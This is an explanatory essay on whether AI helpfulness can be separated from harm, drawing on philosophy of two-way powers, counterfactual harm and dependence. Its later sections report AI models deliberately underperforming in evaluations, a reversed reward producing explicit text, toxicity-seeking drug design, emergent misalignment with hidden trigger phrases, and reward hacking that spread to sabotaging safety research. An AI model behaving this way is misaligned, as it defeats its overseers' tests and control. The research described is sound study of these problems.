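# Can AI systems' capacity to help be separated from their capacity to harm?

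## What it means to separate help from harm

The abilities that make many tools and helpers useful can also make them dangerous. A doctor's knowledge of drugs could be used to poison someone, and a hoist strong enough to lift a patient out of bed can also crush a rib. Separating help from harm means changing a tool or helper so that it loses much of its capacity to harm but little of its capacity to help. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether this is possible. AI developers now face the problem in practice, because people use AI systems for medical advice, companionship and, increasingly, tasks that involve money, locks and medicines.

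Suppose an elderly woman who lives alone has a home assistant that can order her medicines from a pharmacy. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that can act through tools, accounts or machines as well as answer questions. When her blood-pressure tablets run low, it orders a new box to arrive before the old one is empty. The same permission would let it order the wrong drug, or order three months of sleeping pills in a week because a relative with bad motives told it to. It would place the helpful and harmful orders through the same function. People who claim that a system's power to help is the same as its power to harm have this sort of case in mind.

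### Capacity, disposition and opportunity

The claim conflates a system's capacity, disposition and opportunity, which a designer can change independently. Its capacity is what it could bring about if it, or its user, tried. Its disposition is what it tends to do with its capacities. Its opportunity is the access, permissions and circumstances it needs to use a capacity. The home assistant might be able to name two common drugs that are dangerous together (capacity), reliably decline to order them together (disposition), and have no pharmacy account to order from (opportunity).

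An assistant of this kind would probably run on a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece. The developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at continuing a passage. In the process, the model learns a great deal of pharmacology. The developer then trains it further on examples of good and bad answers, so that it behaves like an assistant and answers some requests with a refusal, declining to do what the user asked.

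Training a model to refuse changes its disposition, but the model keeps its knowledge of pharmacology, and a user who finds a wording that the training did not cover may still be able to get it. Developers can change capacity by leaving dangerous material out of the training text (data filtering) or by altering the finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge (unlearning). Spending limits, identity checks on users and a pharmacist who approves each order change opportunity without changing the model.

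The distinction also affects what a safety test can show, because a test that records only refusals measures a model's disposition and reveals little about its capacity. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a model can refuse or deliberately underperform during an evaluation, hiding abilities that surface after release.

### Harm compared with what?

What counts as harm depends partly on what we compare the victim's situation with. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person overall if she would have been better off had it not happened. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, discusses two rivals. One compares the person with how she was before. This works badly in medicine, because a patient with a progressive disease is worse off than last year even under excellent care. The other rival makes no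 comparison and counts anyone in a bad enough state as harmed. Rabenberg objects that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a small harm but is not in a bad state. He also imagines a magician who replaces a torn-off arm with a mediocre one that aches. The patient is still badly off, but it would be odd to say that the magician harmed him.

Harm here means making someone worse off than a stated baseline, usually how they would otherwise have fared. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this idea into a statistical measure in *Counterfactual harm*, and their opening example shows why the measure is useful. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of all patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore leave 80 patients in every hundred alive. But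 treatment 1 kills nobody, while treatment 2 kills 20 patients in every hundred, 10 of whom would have recovered untreated, so the doctor rather than the disease is the cause of those 10 deaths.

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain from an action always splits in this way:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

Utility is a number for how well off the person ends up, and the default is the baseline action, which here is no treatment. For every hundred patients, treatment 1 saves 30 and kills none who would have lived, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10. Both have a net gain of 30 lives, so an algorithm that maximises survival ranks them equally, although doctors would choose treatment 1.

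Their main theorem generalises the point to "factual" objectives, which score an action only by its circumstances and outcome, never by what would have happened otherwise. Ordinary machine-learning objectives are factual. If the user's preferences depend at least partly on outcomes, for the default action and two alternatives, then for any factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes maximising the objective produce needlessly harmful choices. A choice is needlessly harmful if another action would have served the user at least as well with less expected harm. Retraining the system after the change does not fix this. Richens and colleagues apply the theorem to an AI assistant that manages a woman's treatments and learns from feedback in which she and her clinicians penalise harmful actions. The assistant can look safe, yet in some changed environment the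 policy that scores best on its objective would harm her needlessly. The theorem proves only that such changes exist and does not estimate how often they occur.

Ignoring the baseline can also make an assistant less helpful. In another of their examples, Alice has $80 in the stock market and an AI assistant that can scale the investment up by as much as twenty times, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds a certain $10. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by twenty, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. One that penalises risk never makes the clever trade, at any penalty setting, and may cancel the investment instead, because its objective treats ordinary market swings as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that penalises only the losses it causes, compared with leaving the investment as it is, never lowers Alice's expected return.

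In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, the statisticians Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) object that even an ideal trial generally can't determine how many patients are harmed in this sense, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. For treatment 2, a trial would show 50% survival without the drug and 80% with it, which is consistent with the drug harming anywhere from none to 20 of every hundred patients. They propose instead that a treatment harms a patient if, given what the doctor knows about the patient, its expected result is worse than that of the alternative. By that standard neither treatment does harm. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) goes further, arguing that under Mueller and Pearl's assumptions the two approaches always agree about harm when both use the same data.

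The other objection is that the measure can rank options in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an imaginary tuberculosis case with six outcomes, ranked from death (1) to a cure without side effects (6). Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a milder kind of resistance. Judged in pairs by the share of patients who do better, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones, yet at least two-thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so a rule based on expected utility ranks them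 equally.

This is a real trap, but it arises because the example counts patients without regard to how much worse off they are and changes the baseline each time. Richens and colleagues weight each harm by its size and keep one baseline fixed, so every action gets a single score and the ranking cannot be circular. Anyone comparing safeguards should choose a baseline, state it and keep to it.

Disputes about whether a system caused harm are often entirely about which baseline to use. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a system that reads brain scans more accurately than human doctors but misses one operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is the best policy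 available. Under the paper's definition, an event harms someone when it causes an outcome worse than a default level, and people may disagree about the default.

The choice of baseline matters most for omissions. If Alice keeps her golf clubs, Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few would say that she harmed him. In a version from Richens and colleagues, Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The natural default is now that he gets them, so withholding them is a harm. Hanna gives a graver case, in which someone steals a medicine on its way to a patient, who dies without it. The thief only prevented a benefit, but he plainly harmed her. So harm by omission is leaving someone worse off by withholding help that was due or expected. If the home assistant fails to reorder the tablets, a family that pays for that service can complain of harm, while a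 family that never asked it to has only lost a convenience.

### Three meanings of "inseparable"

With a baseline in hand, the claim that help and harm are inseparable breaks into three claims of very different strength.

The conceptual claim is that a helper without the capacity to harm is inconceivable. One coherent description of such a helper would refute it, and treatment 1 looks like one if harm is measured against no treatment. If harm is instead measured against the help that is due, the claim becomes nearly true by definition, since whoever can give help can usually also withhold it. No counterexample refutes that version, but it doesn't help a designer, because it applies equally to a pharmacist and a vending machine.

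The shared-means claim is that the same knowledge, strength or permission lets a system both help and harm, which Aristotle discussed as a two-way power. The claim is about particular systems, and removing whatever a system's harmful acts depend on would test it. If the system can still do the helpful acts, that is evidence against the claim. The claim can be true of a hoist's motor and false of a model's knowledge of nerve agents, which the model doesn't need to answer a question about blood pressure.

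The trade-off claim is that any reduction in harm also reduces benefit. A single change that lowers harm without lowering benefit would refute this, and replacing treatment 2 with treatment 1 appears to be one, since the killings stop and survival stays at 80%. But the result depends on how benefit is counted. Treatment 2 saved 40 patients per hundred who would otherwise have died and treatment 1 saves only 30, so someone who counts lives saved and ignores lives taken will see benefit fall by a quarter. Changes that reduce harm without reducing benefit are also easiest to find in a badly designed system. A defender of the trade-off claim can narrow it to say that the trade-off begins once a designer has made the easy improvements, and refuting that would take evidence from systems that are already well designed.

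Using the same means for help and harm does not imply a trade-off between them. The assistant's helpful and harmful orders go through one pharmacy account, but a limit on that account can still block many of the harmful orders and few of the helpful ones.

### Harm removed against benefit kept

Designing a safeguard requires knowing how much benefit it sacrifices to reduce harm, so both the share of harm it removes and the share of benefit it preserves need to be measured. Pharmacology makes a similar comparison with a drug's therapeutic index, which is its toxic dose divided by its effective dose. These are usually the doses that are toxic to half of a test population and effective in half. Every drug with a finite index can both treat and poison, but some are far safer than others. If a drug works at 10 mg and is toxic at 100 mg, its index is 10, and an ordinary dosing mistake will probably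 do no lasting damage. If the index is 2, doctors have to monitor the patient closely.

The index is a limited model because it describes drugs used as intended, whereas a poisoner picks his own dose. That is one reason some countries restrict how many tablets a shop may sell at once. The index also doesn't show how harm increases between the two doses. Richens and colleagues studied that question with a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, fitted to data from randomised trials. They counted a patient as harmed if his symptoms ended up worse than they would have been without the drug, so their measure excluded side effects. In the model, the dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose halved the expected harm and reduced the effect by 0.2%, while a still lower dose removed 90% of the harm and reduced the effect by 2%. These are outputs of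 a model and not results in patients, but they show that when benefit is near its peak, giving up a little of it can remove much of the harm.

The help and harm from an AI system should both be measured against what people could do without it. Uplift is what a user gains from a system over the other tools available to her. For harmful tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues define it as a ratio, U, of what people achieve with the AI to what they achieve with search engines and other ordinary resources. A U of 1 means that the AI added nothing. The ratio is infinite if people could not do the task at all without the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. The published evidence they collected, on models up to late 2025, is limited. The ratios range from 0.94, in a study of 15 teams planning biological attacks, to 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 on a similar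 task, and several studies found no significant difference. The same ratio can be used for helpful tasks. A safeguard that blocks information available in any library prevents almost no harm, however alarming the information looks.

Suppose the home assistant has permission to order medicines, pay from the woman's bank account, unlock her front door and send messages. A reviewer lists 50 helpful things it can do and 20 harmful ones. The reviewer removes one permission at a time, restoring it before removing the next, and counts the listed acts the assistant can no longer do. Some acts, such as paying for a medicine, need two permissions and appear in two rows.

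| Permission removed | Helpful acts lost (of 50) | Harmful acts lost (of 20) | Benefit kept | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering medicines | 12 | 5 | 76% | 25% |
| Paying from the account | 10 | 7 | 80% | 35% |
| Unlocking the door | 6 | 4 | 88% | 20% |
| Sending messages | 18 | 4 | 64% | 20% |

Payment is the best candidate for removal and messaging the worst. Removing medicine orders altogether is a poor choice because it eliminates about a quarter of the help along with about a quarter of the harm. But the reviewer can instead limit the assistant to reordering what a doctor has already prescribed, in the prescribed quantity. Suppose this limit blocks 4 of the 5 harmful orders and 2 of the 12 helpful ones. The assistant then keeps 96% of its overall benefit and does 20% less harm overall, while using the same pharmacy account.

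These counts are crude because one fatal overdose outweighs any number of late parcels. A better count would weight each act by how good or bad it is and how likely it is. The baseline also matters, because a woman who has stopped keeping track of her own tablets may be worse off after losing the assistant's help than if she had never had the assistant. If the reviewer removes all four permissions at once, 10 helpful acts and 2 harmful ones remain. The assistant can still tell the woman to double her dose and talk her out of calling the doctor.

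## Knowledge that serves both healing and injury

With no permissions left, the home assistant can still do harm through what it knows. The shared-means claim applies to knowledge too, since the pharmacology that lets the assistant warn about a dangerous dose would also let it recommend one. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on two-way powers, Plato was the first Western philosopher to discuss these powers, each of which someone can use to produce either of two opposite results.

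### The guardian and the thief

Plato's *Republic* dates from around 380 BCE. In its first book, Socrates questions Polemarchus, a merchant's son who believes that justice means benefiting friends and harming enemies. Polemarchus goes along with the idea that justice is a craft, like medicine or navigation. When Socrates asks what this craft is good for in peacetime, Polemarchus ends up saying that it keeps deposited money safe. The argument then runs:

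1. Justice is a craft, and its skill lies in guarding money.
2. Whoever is skilled at guarding something is also skilled at stealing it.
3. Therefore the just person is skilled at stealing money.
4. Therefore justice is a kind of stealing.

Socrates supports premise 2 with examples. The boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one. The person who best knows how to guard against a disease is also best at passing it on undetected. A good guardian of an army is also good at stealing a march on the enemy.

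These examples are weaker than Polemarchus realises. A great goalkeeper may be a poor striker. The general guards his own army but steals the enemy's plans, so he doesn't steal what he guards. A nurse who vaccinates children against measles protects them very well but is no better than her neighbours at spreading it. McAleer's better modern example, in *Fathers and Sons*, is that the person most skilled at protecting a computer network is also the most skilled at breaking into it. This is plausible because protecting a network involves looking for its weak spots. Premise 2 seems to hold when the guardian has to understand the attack, but not when she can follow a routine that somebody else worked out.

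McAleer disputes premise 1. People acquire justice by practice, as they do a craft, but crafts, unlike virtues, are morally neutral. A doctor can cure or poison with equal medical skill, whereas nobody displays justice by cheating. Polemarchus can look for a board game partner who plays well and who won't cheat, but these are different qualities. The last step of the argument is also doubtful, because a locksmith may be an excellent burglar without locksmithing being a kind of burglary.

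A page later, Socrates argues instead that harming people is no more the function of a good man than chilling things is the function of heat. His argument rules out harm as a function of justice, but a doctor can still use medical knowledge to heal or to injure.

### The best liar about sums

In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, a travelling teacher named Hippias claims that truthful people and liars are different people. Socrates asks him to consider the question of what three times seven hundred is. Hippias is good at arithmetic, so he could give the right answer faster than anyone. He could also give a wrong answer whenever he wanted, while an ignorant man trying to lie might say 2,100 by accident. The person best able to tell the truth about arithmetic is therefore also the person best able to lie about it.

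Similarly, a student who wants to be sure of scoring zero on a true/false exam has to know the answers. Someone who guesses at 20 questions will probably get about ten right, and has less than one chance in a million of getting all 20 wrong.

Socrates extends the point to other skills. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster, and a doctor who harms patients on purpose knows medicine better than one who harms them by mistake. He then applies the point to justice, which he takes to be a power, a kind of knowledge, or both. On that assumption the more capable soul is the more just one, and when it does wrong, it does so voluntarily. So whoever does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't either.

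According to the *Introduction*, scholars still disagree about whether Plato meant the conclusion seriously. Some think he did, because Socrates keeps comparing virtue to a craft. Others read the ending as showing that the comparison must be wrong. In *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, Stefou defends the dialogue by arguing that the just man refuses to do injustice because he does not want to. On that reading, the good man has the capacity to do wrong but not the disposition. This is a sensible position, but it implies that we cannot rely on a person's skill to keep them honest.

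### Why heat only heats

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle tried to explain why some powers can produce opposite effects and others cannot. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both disease and health. He argued that a skill like medicine rests on an account (*logos* in Greek) of what it aims at, and that "the same rational formula explains a thing and its privation". A privation is the absence of something in a subject that could have had it, as disease is the absence of health in a living body.

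Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, uses an example from an ancient commentary. If health is the right balance of hot and wet elements in the body, anyone who understands this can work out that disease is a lack of that balance. But this account describes health directly and disease only as the absence of what makes a body healthy.

A few chapters later, Aristotle asks what determines whether a doctor uses medicine to heal or to injure. When a fire meets something it can heat and nothing is in the way, the fire must heat it. If medicine worked like that, a doctor who met a patient would have to make him well and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that desire or choice must determine which one the doctor does. The doctor's knowledge is a capacity, the patient is an opportunity, and the doctor's settled desires are a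 disposition.

Knowledge also has to connect with something the doctor can do. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, discusses a passage in which Aristotle follows her reasoning. She starts from what health is. To be healthy, the patient needs an even bodily state, and for that he needs warmth. She continues until she reaches something she can do, such as warming him. Then she acts, and the treatment goes through the same steps in reverse until the patient is well.

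### Is it a power to act or a power to know?

Scholars disagree about what the doctor has the power to do. On the common reading, it is a power to make people healthy or ill. Campbell quotes several versions. Stephen Makin writes that a rational capacity to bring something about is also a capacity to bring about its privation. Jonathan Beere speaks of a single power to produce either of two results, and Kim Frost describes medicine as a power to bring about health and disease. Aristotle's text supports this reading well. He calls these powers sources of change in something else, and he compares medicine with heat, which changes things.

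In a recent article Frost adds that, for Aristotle, both opposite results are "no accident" relative to the power. A skilled poisoning would then be as much an exercise of medicine as a cure is. But Frost also holds that having such a power requires systematic knowledge, so memorising a single remedy isn't enough. The *Introduction* explains this knowledge as an account that reveals rich connections, for example between health, the state of the body and its temperature.

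Campbell argues that the power is only a power to know. On this view, a doctor exercises medicine when she contemplates what health or disease is. To make anyone well or ill, she must also want to do so and reason from her knowledge to a step she can take. Campbell points out that Aristotle explains the two-way character of medicine by a general principle about knowledge, and applies the same principle to first philosophy, the study of being as such, which doesn't produce anything. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle also remarks that people with medical knowledge do not always heal, because something other than knowledge controls whether they act on it.

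Aristotle calls medicine a source of change, which is a difficulty for this reading. Campbell answers that the account of health is a source in the sense that the doctor's deliberation starts from it. That seems a fair answer, though it makes medicine a source of change in a weaker sense than heat is.

If the common reading is right, nobody can take away a doctor's power to make people ill without taking away her medical knowledge. On Campbell's reading, harm requires several powers to work together, so blocking any one of them would prevent it. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because both sides accept that the doctor can heal or harm and that her knowledge alone does neither. A hospital that locks its drug cupboard acts on the other conditions that harm requires, whichever reading of Aristotle is right. Grgić goes further and argues that these powers are two-sided only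 in the abstract, and that once the doctor has decided to heal this patient now, her power is a power to do that.

Aristotle answers the puzzle of the just thief in the first chapter of Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He contrasts capacities and sciences, which deal with opposites, with settled states, which do not produce their opposites. His example is health, which makes a person walk as healthy people walk and never makes her limp. So although knowledge of health can be used to produce disease, health can't. Justice is also a settled state, one that gives people both the ability and the desire to act justly. As the *Introduction* notes, Aristotle also says in Book II that virtuous acts must come from "a firm and unchangeable character".

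This gives a coherent description of a safe helper as someone who knows exactly how to poison you and whose character rules it out. But she is safe only if her character is firm. If training, pressure or a clever request could change it, she would still have the knowledge and could use it.

### From knowing what harms to having a method

Aristotle's argument supports a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. Campbell stresses that, on Aristotle's view, health is one condition and disease is many. A body can fall short of the right balance in countless ways, which have only that lack in common. So someone who knows only what health is can tell that an illness is a departure from it, but not which departure it is, what causes it or how to bring it about.

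Someone who knows the combination to a lock also knows which combinations will fail, but keeping the lock shut doesn't require that knowledge. Much harm likewise requires no expertise. An untrained man with a hammer can injure a patient as badly as a surgeon could. Expertise makes harm more reliable, as Socrates noticed of the skilled liar, and harder to detect, as he noticed of the man who spreads disease. Medical knowledge therefore provides almost no uplift for a crude assault, but it may provide a great deal for a murder that has to look like a natural death.

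However, doctors know more than what health is, and some of their knowledge describes harm directly. A pharmacist learns that two common drugs are dangerous together so that she can keep them apart. The warning leaflet names both drugs, so it also informs a poisoner. Pharmacy schools teach the hazard itself, rather than leaving students to infer it as the negation of health, because nobody can reliably avoid a hazard she doesn't recognise. Drug interactions therefore support the shared-means claim more strongly than Aristotle's own argument does.

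There is still a gap between knowing that something is harmful and having a method that works. Grgić's doctor had to work out specific steps she could take, and a poisoner would have to do the same. The gap is small if the dangerous tablets are already in the bathroom cabinet, but large for anthrax, which a family doctor may be able to recognise and treat without knowing how to grow it. General knowledge of what is harmful yields a working method when anyone could take the remaining steps. When those steps need rare materials or years of practice, the general knowledge is a small part of the danger, and suppressing it would harm patients more than it would hinder an attacker.

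Some useful tools have no knowledge. A smoke alarm sounds when smoke reaches its sensor. It makes no choices and contains no account of fire that an arsonist could use, so it has a one-way power in Aristotle's sense. It can still do harm. A frail man might fall on dark stairs after a false alarm, and a family relying on the alarm might die in a fire if its battery is dead. But those harms don't come from knowledge that serves both healing and injury, so the argument doesn't apply to the alarm.

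One-way powers are not necessarily safe. Fire can only heat, but its heat can warm a pan of soup or burn down the kitchen. Aristotle's opposites were pairs such as hot and cold or health and disease, and neither pair is the same as help and harm. The smoke alarm is safe mainly because the only thing it does, making a loud noise, seldom hurts anyone. That also makes it much less useful, since it can't tell the woman which of two tablets to take.

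### Reversing the sign

A system that can advise a patient about tablets needs some knowledge of what would hurt her, and something must direct that knowledge towards good answers. In many AI systems this is a reward, a number that scores each output. The developer adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward reverses the ranking, so the same score can be used to pick out the worst outputs as well as the best.

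*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI accidentally reversed what a model was being trained to do. The researchers were training versions of GPT-2, an early language model, using people's judgements about which of several passages was best. The score also included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's prose. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model went on writing natural English. The human raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

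The remark about gibberish fits Aristotle's point that there are many ways to lack something. Most ways of failing to write a good passage produce nonsense. The reversed model produced one coherent kind of bad text because the raters had given that kind the lowest marks and the penalty discouraged nonsense. Flipping a sign was enough to produce this text only because people had already described it in some detail.

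Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater halt a training run that was going wrong, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line. Training on human preferences later became a standard way of turning language models into assistants. The arithmetic behind the accident, which happened years ago and involved a weak model, applies to any system that learns from a score.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a small American company's program for proposing new medicines. The program normally rewarded molecules it predicted would work as drugs and penalised those it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on the security risks of new technology, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold,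 including some known chemical weapons that were not in its training data.

The company built its toxicity predictor to keep dangerous molecules out of medicines, so, like the pharmacist, it was studying a hazard directly. Removing the predictor would have made the program less useful for harming people, but also less useful for protecting patients. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon. The researchers did not make or test any of them, the toxicity figures were predictions, and an attacker would still have had to produce the substance and survive the work. The experiment shows how quickly a program for finding medicines can find candidate poisons, but it doesn't measure how much closer the list would bring anyone to a weapon.

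Urbina and colleagues proposed tighter control over access to such programs and a hotline for reporting misuse. Some developers of later biological models have tried to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

In both cases, the system followed a score that someone had reversed. A modern assistant is harder to describe this way because its disposition comes from many rounds of training, and no single number in the finished model represents it. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this disposition is also less firm than a user would expect from the assistant's ordinary behaviour.

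In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with computer code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When they then asked the model a selected set of open questions on subjects other than code, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice about medicines. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means conduct at odds with what the people responsible for a system intend.

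The broad effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. In control experiments, training on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the examples explained that the code was for a computer security class, so the code alone does not explain it. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only if the request contained a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

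The training had very little to do with what GPT-4o knew about medicines. The model could already have described a dangerous dose, but the training made it more likely to recommend one. In Aristotle's terms, its capacity stayed much the same, while what decides between opposite uses of that capacity changed for many subjects at once.

Other groups soon found the same effect with different training material. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a pattern of internal activity that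 resembled a toxic character and strongly predicted whether a model would behave this way. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good conduct.

In all of these studies, researchers trained models on bad examples chosen for the purpose. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Anthropic, used training closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage safety research. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an AI agent. Telling the model during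 training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misconduct, even though the model still cheated. As with the computer security class, an innocent explanation for the bad act kept it from leading to broader misconduct.

These results are evidence against treating a model's dispositions toward different kinds of harm as independent, though they don't show that every flawed batch of training data will produce a malicious assistant. Most of the retrained GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable, and the effect was weaker in some of the other models that Betley and colleagues tried. The reviewer of the home assistant could remove its access to the bank account without changing its access to the pharmacy account. But a company that retrains the same assistant on careless advice about tablets might also change what it says about money or whom it lets in at the front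 door, and would have to test for those changes to find out.

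## Dependence on a helper

Suppose the home assistant loses all its permissions and its information about drugs, and only chimes when a tablet is due. It can no longer poison the woman, argue with her or let in a thief, but it can still leave her worse off than if she had never bought it, if she relies on it and stops doing things she used to do herself.

Before she had the box, she ticked off her tablets on a paper chart, and a neighbour rang every evening to check. She took 90 of every hundred doses on time. With the box she takes 99. Two years later the chart is gone, the neighbour no longer rings and she has stopped keeping track herself. If the box breaks, she takes only 60 doses in a hundred until she finds a new routine. That is 30 fewer than with her old routine, while the working box adds 9, so one month without it cancels the benefit of more than three months with it.

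These numbers are invented, but the argument applies whenever a person relies on a helper and gives up her alternatives. Whoever controls the helper can then hurt her by withdrawing the help, by threatening to withdraw it unless she pays more, or by betraying her, for example by selling her medical records to an insurer, knowing she can't easily leave. None of this takes strength or expertise. But people don't always give up their alternatives. If the woman had kept using her chart and relying on her neighbour, losing the box would only have put her back at 90 doses.

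### Trust and discretion

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the fact that nobody can guard everything they care about. A stamp collector can't watch his stamps all day, so he sometimes has to leave them with someone who could steal them. Her first approximation of trust was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), Baier explained that trust needn't begin with a voluntary act, and that people can trust without having thought about betrayal.

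Her lectures, published as *Trust*, add that people who trust someone are willing to remain in that person's power and give them discretion. A babysitter who has to phone the parents before every decision isn't much help, but a babysitter allowed to decide alone what to do about a fever may decide badly. Discretion is therefore a good example of something that makes both help and harm possible.

Baier also proposed a test, roughly that a trusting relationship is morally sound if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. A company that relies on its customers not knowing when repairs will end fails this test.

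### People who cannot avoid depending

Some people have to depend on others whether they trust them or not. Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that our special duties to children, patients and friends arise because they are vulnerable to what we do, not because we promised them anything. On his view, a company whose machine lets a paralysed man walk owes him something even if the contract doesn't mention it.

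Goodin also set out four conditions that must all hold for a dependent person to be open to exploitation. The helper has more power than she does, she needs the help to protect a vital interest, she can't get it anywhere else, and the helper can decide at will whether to provide it. A diabetic may die without insulin, but if her town has three pharmacies, no single pharmacist can demand much in return for it.

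Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe disabilities, objected to treating independence as the goal for everyone. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she pointed out that infants and people with profound disabilities need carers who have power over them. She argued that this inequality becomes domination only when someone uses the power against the other person's interests and for no legitimate purpose. She was also concerned about the carers. They often can't earn a living while looking after someone and so come to depend on a third person, which means that protecting the person being cared for requires supporting the carer too.

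Her argument counts against a principle in Google DeepMind's *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024) that people's relationships with AI assistants must not rely on "emotional or material dependence". Read literally, the principle would rule out assistants for the people who need them most.

### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit thinks that one person can dominate another without misusing power. His example in *Republicanism* (1997) is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and nothing forces him to consider the slave's interests. A woman whose only carer is her nephew may be in a milder version of this position. He has never been unkind, but she doesn't object when he reads her post, because she can't risk annoying him.

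Pettit allows that stopping help can be a kind of interference. He gives the example of a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly stay kind takes away less freedom than Pettit supposes. Thomas Simpson adds that any large enough group of people could gang up on anyone, so if the mere ability to interfere is domination, nobody can be free. These are good objections to Pettit's general theory. But the woman with the nephew is already worse off because she puts up with things she would otherwise refuse, and this would be true even if he were unlikely to leave.

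Fiduciary law regulates such power without taking it away. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. A trustee can sell the family house, but he has to avoid conflicts of interest, keep accounts and give up any profit he makes from his position without permission. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, although the child could not have obtained the lease anyway. If a trustee could keep such a lease, he would have a reason not to try hard to renew it for the child.

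These duties also govern how help ends. A lawyer who drops a client generally has to give reasonable notice and return the client's papers, and a doctor who abandons a patient without giving them time to find another doctor may be liable. The helper can still do harm but has less reason to. However, courts usually act only after the damage is done, and only if somebody sues. A duty of loyalty also can't keep a service running if the company that provides it is insolvent and can't pay its engineers.

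### Is stopping help a way of harming?

Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), argued that whether withdrawing aid counts as killing or letting die depends on who provided the aid and whether it still requires effort from them. A Dutch boy who plugs a leaking dike with his finger and walks away after many hours lets the townspeople drown, but he doesn't kill them. A worker who seals a pipe that is leaking poison and removes the seal a year later kills the people who drink the water, because the seal would have held without further effort from him. Someone who removes another person's aid also kills, like an enemy who pulls away the net that a firefighter has placed under a falling man.

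On this account, a company that refuses to repair a device resembles the boy, while one that remotely disables a working device resembles the worker. An AI model on a company's servers needs electricity and hardware for every answer, so retiring it is closer to the boy's case.

Leaving can still be harmful. Suppose the boy had told the town's engineers to go home because he would deal with the leak. If he then walks away, he has harmed the town by leaving it worse off than if he had never come, whether he killed anyone or let them die. If he had promised to stay until morning, leaving is also a harm by omission.

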